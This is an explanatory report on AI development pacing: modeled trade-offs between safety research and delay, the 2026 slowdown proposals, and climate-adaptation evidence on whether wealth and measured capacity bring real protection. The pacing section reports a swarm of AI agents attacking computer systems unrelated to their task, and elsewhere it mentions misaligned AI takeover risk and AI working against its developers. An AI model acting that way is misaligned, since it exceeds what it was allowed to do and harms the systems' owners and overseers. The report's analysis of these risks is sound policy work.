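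A regulator who kept the risk ceiling and gave up the deadline would have to accept long delays if research were less productive than assumed. In Gan's simulation, keeping the ceiling requires 12 months of delay at the assumed productivity, 25 months at half of it and 52 months at a quarter. A rule that fixes the shares of compute instead keeps the dates fixed and lets the risk vary.

### Learning first and then replaying development

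Under Gan's main plan, "learn-then-replay", the lab puts all its compute into safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path exactly one year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so capability research needs only 12.5 percent of the total instead of 50 percent, and the rest can go to safety. The plan uses the compute overhang for protection, whereas an ordinary pause would leave the lab free to use it for a faster jump in capability.

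The table shows productivity relative to the assumed value, so 0.69 means research produces 69 percent as much knowledge per month as assumed. The shares of compute are for capability research, safety research and customers, in that order.

| Plan | Months of learning first | Shares of compute during development | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Chance of catastrophe at assumed productivity | Five-year services lost |
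|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 50 / 5 / 45 | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | 0 |
| Replay, all spare compute to safety | 12 | 12.5 / 87.5 / 0 | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| Replay, usual safety share | 12 | 12.5 / 5 / 82.5 | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |
| Cheapest replay at assumed productivity | 7.5 | 21 / 40 / 39 | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

If productivity is only 0.69, the plan that gives all spare compute to safety still keeps both promises and leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. Over the first two years they lose all of it, because they get nothing until the lab finishes in month 30. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan does not know whether any plan would work.

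The monthly ceiling is a weak guarantee by itself. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would have a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. The risk is much lower under learn-then-replay because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period.

The plan also relies on lessons from early models remaining useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, safety research would have to be more productive than assumed for the plan to achieve both promised results.

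Amodei's point about bacteria suggests waiting for better models before pausing, and Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety. In the basic scenario, pausing immediately works best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge is lost as well. The best pause then starts in month 9.2 and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Better models would make safety research more useful, but that is a weak reason to delay a slowdown once the dangerous period has begun.

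### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up. It also judged that capping each company's risk, as estimated by outside assessors, would reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 40 percent. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause at the start and calculates how productive safety research would have to be for the pause to give the same result. A month of research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Other inputs, such as the shares of compute, are Gan's own illustrations.

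This extrapolates a long way from one judgment. In the fitted pause, a year of safety research cuts later hazard to a little over a third. Learn-then-replay requires safety knowledge to cut the final model's hazard, including transition risk, by a factor of about 114. Safety research might run out of easy discoveries long before that, but the only such limit modeled is the diminishing returns to compute.

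Gan also cites lower forecasts of the danger. A forecasting group put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower figure reduces the estimated chance of catastrophe under every plan, so the 8 percent estimate depends on starting from 75 percent. The productivity thresholds stay the same because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion.

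### More safety research without a slowdown

A lab could also free up compute for safety research by serving its customers less, without delaying anything. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* examines this option with the same basic model. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or less than half a percent of five years' services. With shares held constant, safety research gets about 15 percent of compute instead of 5, and customers get 35 percent instead of 45.

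If the lab does more of the extra safety research early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent on the lower forecast. Every new capability still arrives on its original date. Slowing capability research as well, at the same total cost to customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point under the rules tested.

So more safety research may bring the first large reduction in risk, without any delay. The plans in the table that reduce risk to 8 percent or less delay progress by 7.5 to 12 months and cost customers much more. For comparison, Anthropic reported that it used about 6 percent of its research compute on safety in one week of 2026.

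When a regulator wants more safety research than this, the lab can take the compute from customer services or from capability research, which delays the end of development. The better choice depends on how much of the compute freed at the end of development customers can use. If they can use most of it, a delay deprives them of a lot, and they do better to give up some services now. If they can use little of it, it is better to take compute from capability research and accept the delay. In the baseline scenario, the dividing line is a customer share of 63.5 percent of the lab's compute after completion.

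### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Gan describes four options that the AI Futures Project put forward in August. The first is a temporary pause that leaves all compute for customers. The second reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. The third allows labs to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The fourth has outside assessors enforce a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month.

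In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace among democratic countries, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators.

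*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic's own wait will be 14 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Its 14-day wait could lengthen over time (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

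At Gan's assumed productivity, a lab that did nothing but safety research for 90 days would roughly halve all later hazard. Doing the same for 14 days would remove about 10 percent, or about 4 percent if the lab spent only the usual share of its research on safety. Waits like these would recur with each new model, so their effects could add up. But a wait only restricts how the lab uses its newest model. It doesn't require any safety research, and the lab can continue capability research with older models.

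The time could also help people outside the AI labs. Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, mentions using it to improve security around biological laboratories, and Amodei mentions public debate. Gan's model includes only the AI labs' safety research, so it leaves out any benefit from this kind of adaptation.

American politicians have shown little interest in requiring a slowdown. In September, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). David Sacks, who shaped the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the labs to go ahead and slow down by themselves. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful one. The November proposals were also poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges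 Congress to Regulate AI*.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made the first proposal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, without argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

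The AI Futures Project considers the proposals a step in the right direction but far too short. Writing for the group in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. This view is much more pessimistic about safety research than Gan's, which starts from the group's own 40 percent figure and concludes that a year of delay and enough compute can bring the risk down to 2 percent. The American lead over China is far shorter than the many years needed, so Lifland thinks the United States would probably need an international agreement, and should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious. If China refused a deal and seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

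## Does growing wealth turn into protection? Evidence from climate change

The argument for speed also depends on wealth and capability turning into protection. Nobody has decades of data on harm from advanced AI, but economists have made the same claim about climate change since the early 1990s, and it can be checked against records of crops, deaths and storm damage, some of which go back to about 1950. Researchers can match these records with weather data to see whether a hot day does less harm once a society has grown richer.

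### Schelling's conjecture

Thomas Schelling, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made the claim in an early-1990s essay now on Econlib. Farming and forestry then made up less than 3 percent of American output. If farm productivity fell by a third over half a century, the country would lose about 1 percent of its income, and Americans would have to wait until 2051 for the income per person they could have had in 2050.

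Poor countries are more exposed to climate change because farming supports 30 percent or more of the population in much of the developing world, and many diseases there depend on the climate. Both weaknesses shrink as a country grows richer, so Schelling concluded that poor countries' "best defense against climate change will be their own continued development". He thought that if rich countries were ready to spend $200 billion a year on cutting emissions for the sake of poor countries, the poor countries would probably ask for the money now instead.

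Resources for the Future's *Developing Countries Will Suffer Most from Global Warming* summarises a later lecture in which Schelling compared Singapore with Malaysia. When the two separated, about 40 years earlier, they were equally undeveloped and Singapore was full of mosquitoes. Singapore then grew rich. Travellers still bring malaria in, but doctors treat them quickly and the disease does not spread. Schelling said malaria was still widespread in Malaysia.

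### What an economic model implies

Anthoff and Tol (2011), in *Schelling's Conjecture on Climate and Development*, tested the idea in FUND, a computer model of the economy and the climate that covers 16 world regions. FUND calculates the damage to farming, health, coasts and so on separately, and each type of damage depends on income in its own way. Most such models can't test the idea. In the widely used DICE model, for example, the damage at a given temperature is always the same share of income, so doubling income doubles the damage by assumption.

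Anthoff and Tol calculated the income elasticity of damage, which is the percentage change in damage when a region becomes 1 percent richer:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\partial D}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{Y}{D}$$

D is the damage from climate change, measured in money, and Y is income. If ε is −0.5, a region that becomes 10 percent richer suffers about 5 percent less damage, in line with Schelling's conjecture. If ε is 0.5, damage rises by about 5 percent but falls as a share of income. If ε is above 1, damage grows faster than income.

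Among regions that climate change harms on balance, only two ever have a negative elasticity. In the former Soviet Union, it lasts a decade. In sub-Saharan Africa, where extra income prevents many deaths from malaria and diarrhoea, it disappears towards the middle of the century. The model assumes that the region has left extreme poverty by then, and there are fewer such deaths left to prevent.

Elsewhere, damage rises with income. In several regions it rises faster than income for a time, partly because richer people value things like threatened species more. Later in the century, farm losses make up most of the damage. In FUND, these losses grow more slowly than income but keep growing, so cutting emissions becomes the better way to reduce damage.

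Anthoff and Tol call this limited support for Schelling. The model takes its elasticities for each type of damage from earlier studies of a few places, so it shows what those estimates imply when combined but adds no new evidence that wealth protects people. It also leaves out catastrophes and uses a single scenario, in which every poor region grows quickly. If some regions stay poor all century, extra income could remain their best protection for much longer.

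### Measuring the harm from one extra degree

In *Are We Adapting to Climate Change?*, Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2024) examined whether sensitivity, the harm from a fixed change in climate, has actually fallen over the decades. Their method counts anything that lowers sensitivity, such as a sea wall or a faster ambulance service, whether or not people had the climate in mind.

They collected 21 sets of data, each with at least 20 years of observations of the same places. These include monthly deaths in American counties since 1968, crop yields in Brazil since 1974 and civil conflict across Africa since about 1990. In its simplest form, their equation is

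$$y_{it} = \beta_d\, c_{it} + \alpha_i + \delta_t + e_{it}$$

Here y is the outcome in place i and year t, such as the logarithm of the maize yield, c is the temperature, and e is noise. The term α removes lasting differences between places, such as better soil, and δ removes whatever affects every place in the same year, such as a world recession. What remains is a comparison of each place's warmer and cooler years. The coefficient β is the sensitivity, which the researchers estimate separately for each decade d. If a year that is 1°C warmer cut yields by 6 percent in the 1970s and by 3 percent in the 2010s, sensitivity has halved.

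Many of the relationships are curves, because both heat and cold kill people. For these, Burke and colleagues estimate a curve for each decade and average its slope over the temperatures that people experienced. Mild days weigh heavily in this average because they are so common.

Sensitivity fell significantly for six of the 21 outcomes: American maize yields, European wheat yields, European deaths, and American incomes, violent crime and deaths from injury. It rose for five, including Brazilian maize and soybeans, African civil conflict and American suicides. The other ten showed no statistically significant change.

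Some of the six improvements are less encouraging than they look. The effect of temperature on American violent crime has fallen by about a third since the 1980s, but most of that decline happened more than 20 years ago. In the European data on weekly deaths, hot days became less deadly while very cold days became more so. Both changes make an extra degree of warming less harmful on balance, but the second is not progress.

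The ten unclear estimates are too imprecise to rule out a meaningful improvement or deterioration, so they don't show that nothing changed. Burke and colleagues conclude that existing efforts have largely failed to reduce climate impacts in aggregate, which is a somewhat stronger claim than ten inconclusive results can support. But if growing wealth reliably reduced sensitivity, we would expect sensitivity to have fallen in more than six of the 21 cases.

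### Maize in Brazil, heat in America and France

Brazilian maize yields were roughly twice as sensitive to warming in the 2010s as in the 1970s. Farmers had moved to a far more intensive system that still relied mostly on rain. Older weather records may also be less accurate, which would make the early sensitivity look smaller than it was.

Heat deaths in the United States are weaker evidence that wealth brings protection. Wealth did protect Americans over the twentieth century, when heat became far less deadly, in large part because of air conditioning. But the progress later stalled. The extra deaths on a day of 30 or 35°C declined through the 2000s and then rebounded. In the most recent decade, such a day was deadlier than in either of the two decades before, and not significantly less deadly than in the 1970s and 1980s, when Americans were much poorer.

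Warming still prevents more deaths in the United States than it causes, because Americans experience many more very cold days than very hot ones. That benefit is shrinking because cold days have become less deadly since the 1990s, and people have moved to hotter parts of the country.

France took measures to protect people after a deadly heat wave in 2003, and its heat deaths fell substantially in the 2010s compared with earlier decades. This is probably the clearest success in the study. But heat had been deadlier in France than elsewhere in Europe before the 2010s, and the improvement only brought the country level with its neighbours. Copying measures that already work elsewhere is easier than protecting people from something no country has dealt with.

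### Why sensitivity falls slowly

Burke and colleagues discuss eight possible explanations for their results. Two concern measurement: better weather data and other environmental changes, such as more humid hot days. They think better data can explain few of the results. A third, that there is more property to destroy, is unlikely because they measure losses in proportion to the property that exists.

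A more interesting explanation is that people value other things more than low sensitivity. Farmers who plant maize more densely get a larger harvest in most years but lose more in a drought. This can be a sensible choice, and the best level of sensitivity is probably not zero. Yu, Miao and Khanna (2021) found the opposite trade-off in *Maladaptation of U.S. corn and soybeans to a changing climate*. Between 1951 and 2017, greater tolerance of heat and drought raised American corn yields by 33 percent, but lower productivity in normal weather reduced them by 41 percent.

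Reducing other dangers can also increase sensitivity to climate. A field short of nutrients has little harvest to lose in a drought, but once the farmer adds fertilizer, the harvest depends more on the weather.

Some protection is accidental. Families bought air conditioners mostly for comfort, and community health centres and stricter gun laws turned out to reduce temperature-related deaths. Such benefits may be common, but nobody can count on them to occur where they are needed.

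The remaining reasons are lack of information and the cost of protection. People may not know that heat is harming them or what to do about it. Breeding a crop that tolerates drought takes many years, and there is no proven way to stop hot weather from contributing to conflict. Where a solution exists, people may not be able to borrow the money to pay for it. Even in the United States, low-income households often use their air conditioning less on hot days because they can't afford to run it.

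### Why rich places are a poor guide to how fast others will adapt

Researchers often predict adaptation by comparing places. If heat kills fewer people in rich regions than in poor ones, they can estimate how much protection goes with each extra dollar of income and apply that estimate to a poor region that is expected to get richer. The method has advantages, since economists can forecast income and can also use the comparison to estimate what adaptation costs.

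But the difference between a rich and a poor region may have taken decades or centuries to develop. Rich regions also tend to have older institutions, better buildings and habits suited to their climate, so the protection attributed to income may come from these instead. Suppose that most of the protection comes from better housing, and that a country doubles its income in 20 years but replaces only 2 percent of its original housing each year. After 20 years, 40 percent of the homes are new, so the country has only about 40 percent of the protection predicted from the comparison. The forecast may still come true, but 30 years late. Indices that score countries' adaptive capacity have a similar weakness, because they measure the resources a country could use to adapt, not what it has done.

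Burke and colleagues don't think their results contradict the comparisons between places. Both can be right if wealth leads to protection slowly. Schelling's example fits this, since Singapore had about 40 years for that to happen.

### Farmers who had time to adjust

Farming is a good test of whether people adapt when they have time, because farmers lose money if they don't. In *Adaptation to Climate Change*, Burke and Emerick (2016) used the large differences in temperature change among American counties between 1980 and 2000. Some counties warmed by more than 2°F, while others cooled by half a degree. Of two Iowa counties only 80 miles apart, one warmed and the other cooled.

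The American Economic Association's *Can American agriculture adapt to a hotter climate?* (2016) reports that when heat took farmers by surprise, each additional 24 hours above 84°F (29°C) in a season cut that year's corn yield by 0.56 percent. Over two decades, farmers in the warming counties could have switched to other seeds or put in irrigation, but the same amount of heat still cut yields by 0.44 percent. That loss is about a fifth smaller, and the difference may be due to chance. For soybeans, the loss was 32 percent smaller over the longer period, but this wasn't statistically significant either. Farm revenue showed no sign that farmers had escaped the losses by switching to other crops.

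Burke and Emerick conclude that adaptation offset less than half of the short-run harm, and more likely none of it. They could not observe what individual farmers did, so the reason is unclear. Farmers may have noticed that the climate was changing but had no good options, or they may have been slow to notice, which would leave more room for hope.

A much larger 2025 study in *Nature* by Andrew Hultgren and colleagues covers six staple crops in more than 12,000 regions of 55 countries. According to the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*, the team estimates that if emissions keep rising, farmers' adjustments will offset about a third of the losses in 2100. Global yields would be 24 percent lower than without climate change, compared with 11 percent lower if emissions fell rapidly to net zero.

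The wealthiest regions lose the most in these projections, 41 percent on average, against 28 percent in the poorest. Many rich regions are breadbaskets that now have some of the world's best growing conditions, so they have more to lose from a change in climate. Their wealth doesn't protect their crops enough to offset this, but it does let them buy food from elsewhere.

### The case for optimism

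Many outcomes have improved greatly while the planet has warmed. In a reply to Burke's group, Patrick Brown points to higher crop yields, lower death rates from famine, less malaria, and less disaster damage as a share of the property at risk. He calls this "super-adaptation", meaning that society changes faster than the climate and ends up better off.

His best evidence is Formetta and Feyen's *Empirical evidence of declining global vulnerability to climate-related hazards* (2019). Between the 1980s and 2007–2016, the global death rate from climate-related hazards among people exposed to them fell by a factor of 6.5, and the rate of economic loss fell by a factor of nearly 5. Both rates measure harm in proportion to exposure, so the declines can't be dismissed as a by-product of general progress. Vulnerability also falls as wealth rises, most steeply at the lowest incomes, which agrees with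 what Anthoff and Tol found for very poor regions. Our World in Data's *The world has become more resilient to disasters* cites a separate World Meteorological Organization estimate that deaths from weather disasters fell almost threefold between 1970 and 2019.

People in low-income countries still die from disasters at 4.4 times the rate of people in high-income countries, according to ClimateChangePost (2019). It also notes that disaster databases usually count only direct losses, which can leave out delayed deaths. Burke's group found that American death rates stay higher for up to 15 years after a tropical cyclone, and that this long-run toll has changed little since the 1950s. Better warnings and stronger buildings may save people from the storm itself but do little about the lost income and disrupted health care that follow.

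Burgess, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *The economics of climate adaptation optimism*, turn the objection into a general argument. Matthew Burgess explains in Guided Civic Revival's *Economic development is key to addressing climate change* that they split the trend in an outcome into parts:

$$\text{trend} = \underbrace{\text{sensitivity to climate} \times \text{rate of climate change}}_{\text{climate effect}} + \underbrace{\text{sensitivity to affluence} \times \text{growth in income}}_{\text{development effect}} + \text{everything else}$$

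The development effect is often at least ten times as large as the climate effect. For cereals, the group combined the losses that Hultgren's team projects with an analysis of how development raises yields, and found that the gains from development were much larger than the losses. If growth matters this much, a climate policy that slows it could leave people with worse harvests and more deaths from disasters, even if it reduces warming. This would be an objection to costly prevention in general, and people who favour faster AI progress make a similar argument.

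The case for costly emissions cuts depends on how much protection growth brings. In *The Economics of Climate Adaptation Optimism*, a newsletter post about a working paper he co-wrote, Pielke says that such cuts could do more harm than good in many scenarios if each 1 percent of growth lowers death and damage rates by 0.5 percent. But income, education and technology have all risen together, so it is hard to know how much of the fall in these rates would have happened with slower growth.

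The group still wants emissions to reach net zero, and Burgess accepts that adaptation doesn't lower the chance of passing a climate tipping point this century.

### How both sides can be right

Brown uses Brazilian soybeans to explain the disagreement. His figures, in tonnes per hectare, are:

| Decade | Normal season | Season 1°C hotter | Loss | Loss as a share of the normal yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
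| 1970s | 1.50 | 1.42 | 0.08 | 5% |
| 2010s | 3.00 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 11% |

In Brazil, a hot season in the 2010s produced 88 percent more soybeans than one in the 1970s, so Brazilians were better off. Burke's group counts the same history as a failure to adapt, because the percentage lost to one degree of warming has doubled. Brown says heat is more damaging only relative to the rising average yield, not in absolute terms, but by his own numbers the loss per hectare has roughly quadrupled, from 0.08 to 0.33 tonnes.

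Sensitivity also matters more when the climate changes faster. In the invented example below, income grows by 20 percent over a decade and each 1 percent of growth raises yields by 0.5 percent, so the development effect is always +10 percent.

| Loss per 1°C | Warming over the decade | Climate effect | Development effect | Change in yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2°C | −1% | +10% | +9% |
| 10% | 0.2°C | −2% | +10% | +8% |
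| 10% | 2°C | −20% | +10% | −10% |

Doubling the sensitivity barely affects the harvest when warming is slow, so someone watching only the harvest would see nothing wrong. If warming is ten times faster, the doubled sensitivity turns a rising yield into a falling one.

The trend in outcomes shows whether people are better off than their parents were, but estimating how much harm another degree would do, and so how much good preventing it would do, requires knowing how sensitive outcomes are to temperature. In the World Bank's *How should we measure climate adaptation?*, the economist Patrick Behrer makes a related point. If pupils in air-conditioned schools get better marks, that alone doesn't show that air conditioning protects them from heat. One has to check whether their marks fall less on hot days than those of pupils in schools without it.

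Sensitivity to heat is the more direct measure of whether wealth turns into protection. Fertilizer raises yields in cool years as well as hot ones, so it compensates for losses without preventing them. That is fine for soybeans, because one tonne can replace another, but compensation works less well for deaths, because saving one person doesn't make up for losing another.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

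Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation to AI as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of spread, which is close to Burke's sensitivity. One could measure it by tracking, for instance, how much money criminals steal per thousand attempts with the same phishing tool. Total fraud losses and national income would not measure it. An economy could grow quickly thanks to AI while each attack became more damaging, just as Brazil's harvests grew while the share lost to heat rose.

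The obstacles to adaptation probably apply to AI too. A small firm may not know it is exposed to a new kind of attack, or may not be able to afford better security. It may also connect more of its business to AI because this is profitable, and then lose more when something fails. The climate evidence suggests that growth helps most where people lack the basics, so a clinic with no technical staff might gain more from extra money than a large bank.

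The largest difference between climate change and AI is speed. Schelling expected climates to "migrate" slowly, so that Kansas might come to resemble Oklahoma but not Oregon. He warned that a sudden change, such as a shift in the Gulf Stream, would undermine his conclusion. Warming gives societies decades to adapt, yet their sensitivity to it has mostly not fallen. The dangerous period in Gan's model lasts only 18 months at full speed. Protection that took as long as it did in France, where the improvement appeared in the decade after the heat wave, would come far too late.

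People may not notice slow change. A sudden, visible danger can prompt a faster response, as the 2003 heat wave did in France, so the climate record may understate what societies can do in an emergency. But France responded only after many people had died.

Weather also doesn't react to defences, whereas criminals do. If half of all hospitals improve their security, attackers can concentrate on the other half or look for a new method. Measuring sensitivity against last year's attacks may therefore make a society look safer than it is. This problem applies to misuse, and possibly to AI systems that work against their developers. Accidents are more like weather, so the climate comparison suits them better.

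The last difference favours the optimists. An AI model that can find flaws in software can also help to repair them, whereas warming does not help people develop protections against it. Faster AI progress could also shorten the years of research needed for some kinds of protection, such as new crop varieties. In the climate record, though, much of the delay comes after the invention. The American families who leave their air conditioners off on hot days do so because they can't afford the electricity. AI would have to make protection cheaper to run and easier to adopt, as well as quicker to invent, before we could expect much better results than in the climate record.

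## Why is adaptive capacity overestimated?

Adaptive capacity reduces harm only if somebody uses it to carry out a measure that works. People treat countries with adaptive capacity as protected, which is like counting a family as protected because it owns an air conditioner it can't afford to run. In *Climatic risks to adaptive capacity*, Serdeczny, Andrijevic and colleagues (2024) distinguish capacity from effectiveness, which is whether a measure reduces the risk once it is in place. They report that there is still little evidence of how effective climate adaptation is in practice.

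The gap can be large. Suppose 90 percent of a country's hospitals can afford offline backups of their records, 60 percent of those hospitals have made them, and the backups restore properly at 70 percent of the hospitals that have them. Someone who looks at budgets would conclude that 90 percent of hospitals are ready, and someone who looks at policies would conclude that 54 percent are. Only 38 percent could restore their records after an attack.

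### National averages

*Questioning Complacency* (O'Brien et al., 2006), a review of research on climate impacts in Norway, disputes the assumption that the country will adapt easily because it is rich and well governed. It finds that high national capacity hides barriers to adaptation, particularly among the people most vulnerable to climate change. A small municipality, for example, may have no engineer who can plan for floods even when the national budget is in surplus. Some regions and industries are also much more sensitive than the country as a whole, and indirect effects may matter more than the direct damage to any one sector.

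Averaging different kinds of capacity can mislead too. Responding to a cyberattack requires at least noticing it, getting the right people to act, and restoring the systems. If each of these three steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the average score is 80 percent but the whole response succeeds only 51 percent of the time. If the first two always work and the third works 40 percent of the time, the average is still 80 percent but the response succeeds only 40 percent of the time. In an average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, which often can't happen in an emergency.

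### Capacity that shocks wear down

Forecasts of adaptation often treat capacity as fixed. According to Serdeczny and colleagues, most quantitative models of climate impacts assume that people adapt optimally. Experts who judge whether a measure is feasible usually assume today's capacity, although the worst impacts will come later. The group therefore searched the IPCC's 2022 report on climate impacts for evidence that climate damage reduces the money and skills a society needs to adapt.

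Research has found several ways in which climate change reduces people's capacity to adapt to it. Higher temperatures slow economic growth in Africa, and lenders charge developing countries more as those countries become more vulnerable to climate change. Floods keep people from schools and clinics. Children who miss education earn less as adults, and heat reduces how much work people can do. Some analyses find that economies recover from disasters after two years on average, while others find that the effects of cyclones last 15 to 20 years.

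This evidence shows downward pressure on capacity, which growth may still outweigh. For countries such as Nigeria and Somalia, projections that use governance and gender equality as stand-ins for capacity vary from no improvement to a threefold increase by late this century. The review doesn't estimate the net effect.

The frequency of shocks can matter as much as their size. For example, two cities might each hold an emergency reserve of 100, which they can refill by 10 a year, and each disaster uses up 30. If disasters hit one city every four years, its reserve is full again before each one. If they hit the other every two years, its reserve is 10 lower each time, and it has only 20 left when the ninth disaster arrives and it needs 30. An assessor who visited before the first disaster would have given both cities the same score.

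Faster AI progress could put a society in the position of the second city by shortening the time between new kinds of attack. A hospital's security staff would still be cleaning up after one when the next began. AI may also speed up recovery and refill the reserve faster, but an assessment of capacity on a single date can't show which of these is happening.

### The Global Health Security Index and COVID-19

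Measures of capacity rarely face a direct test, but COVID-19 tested one in 2020. The Global Health Security Index, first published in October 2019, scored 195 countries on how well prepared they were for epidemics. Its 140 questions were answered from public information, and many asked whether a country had a particular law, plan or system. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom came second with 77.9. Both went on to have more COVID-19 deaths per person than many countries with much lower scores.

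Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States was slow to use its capacity for testing. It had some of the best laboratories in the world, but the first test kits that its public health agency sent out in February 2020 were faulty, and many laboratories waited weeks for a test that worked.

Early studies found that the index did badly across countries as well. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken et al., 2020) concluded that it predicted the burden of COVID-19 "in the opposite direction", with higher-scoring countries recording more cases and deaths.

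That comparison is biased against the index because countries with high scores tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 is far more likely to kill old people. These countries also record deaths more completely. If one country records 90 percent of its COVID-19 deaths and another records 20 percent, the second can have four times as many deaths and still report fewer.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality*. Excess mortality is the number of deaths above the normal level for the period, so it includes deaths that nobody attributed to the virus. When they also adjusted for age, countries with higher index scores had lower excess mortality.

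Adjusting for age doesn't always make the index predictive, though. A study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) allowed for age and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either the infection rate or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Trust affects whether people follow advice, so it has more to do with whether countries use their capacity than with whether they have it.

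The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the studies measured different outcomes and adjusted for different things. The index probably helps somewhat in predicting which countries will do better, though part of the reason may be that countries with high scores are richer. But it was a poor guide to how the top-ranked countries would do, and treating first place as a reason to relax would have been a serious mistake.

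### Indicators for AI

Researchers are now building similar measures for AI, partly out of the same index. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to assess how well a country could handle cyberattacks and chemical or biological attacks that use advanced AI. They start with concepts that nobody can observe directly and then choose things that can be counted to stand in for them. There are three concepts:

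- Vulnerability is the background conditions that make harm more likely or worse, such as heavy reliance on online services. One indicator is the share of people who use the internet.
- Coping capacity is what a country can use immediately after a shock. Indicators include stockpiles of medicines and how quickly organisations install software repairs.
- Adaptive capacity has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this report. It covers policies and other measures that reduce risk over the longer term, such as security standards or rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

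The data can come from questionnaires, expert judgment or published statistics. Some measures are only loosely related to what they represent. For instance, the framework uses the number of developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a stand-in for the number of cybersecurity professionals.

Gandhi's group tried the framework on Australia. Their results contain several pairs of facts that give quite different impressions of the same country.

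| Area | Encouraging figure | Less encouraging figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Top tier of a United Nations agency's global index | Only 15 percent of government entities met the required security practices in 2024 |
| Research that could be misused | Second in the world | A score of only 50 percent, and no requirement to screen synthetic DNA orders before sale |
| Chemical and biological emergencies | A national health response plan since 2018 | Two of six Queensland hospitals in a survey had held training in the past year |

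Most of the encouraging figures record whether a plan exists or how a country ranks, and a country can rank second in the world at something every country does badly. The hospital survey is tiny, so it is weak evidence about Australia as a whole, but it at least records something people did.

Gandhi and colleagues gave Australia no overall resilience score, because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough and no comparable figures for other countries. They say better indicators will need evidence of how AI causes harm in practice. They also left out loss of control over AI, because nobody has yet defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal with it.

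One suggested use of the framework makes errors more harmful. Gandhi and colleagues propose that developers could consult it before releasing a model. If a country is resilient to cyberattack, a model with some ability to attack computers might deserve less concern there. This is sensible if the assessment is right, but if it overstates the country's resilience, the country gets weaker safeguards than it needs.

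### The extension to companies

Companies as well as governments make decisions that affect resilience. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to companies that supply AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The original framework treats society as the setting into which a company releases AI, while the adapted version is used to assess how the company affects that setting.

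It has 16 indicators. Four concern vulnerability, including how widely a company's agents are used and how much they may do without human approval. Another four concern coping, such as whether someone can halt an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the damage its agents cause. The other eight concern longer-term measures, such as outside testing and public incident reports. Selling more agents therefore counts as adding to society's vulnerability, although national statistics on AI adoption would normally record those sales as progress.

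As a trial, the researchers searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages. Microsoft's coverage was strongest where resilience helps sell products, such as security software and tools that verify an agent's identity. It was weaker on emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed, and limits the company promises in advance never to cross. Many high-risk uses trigger an internal notification instead of being forbidden.

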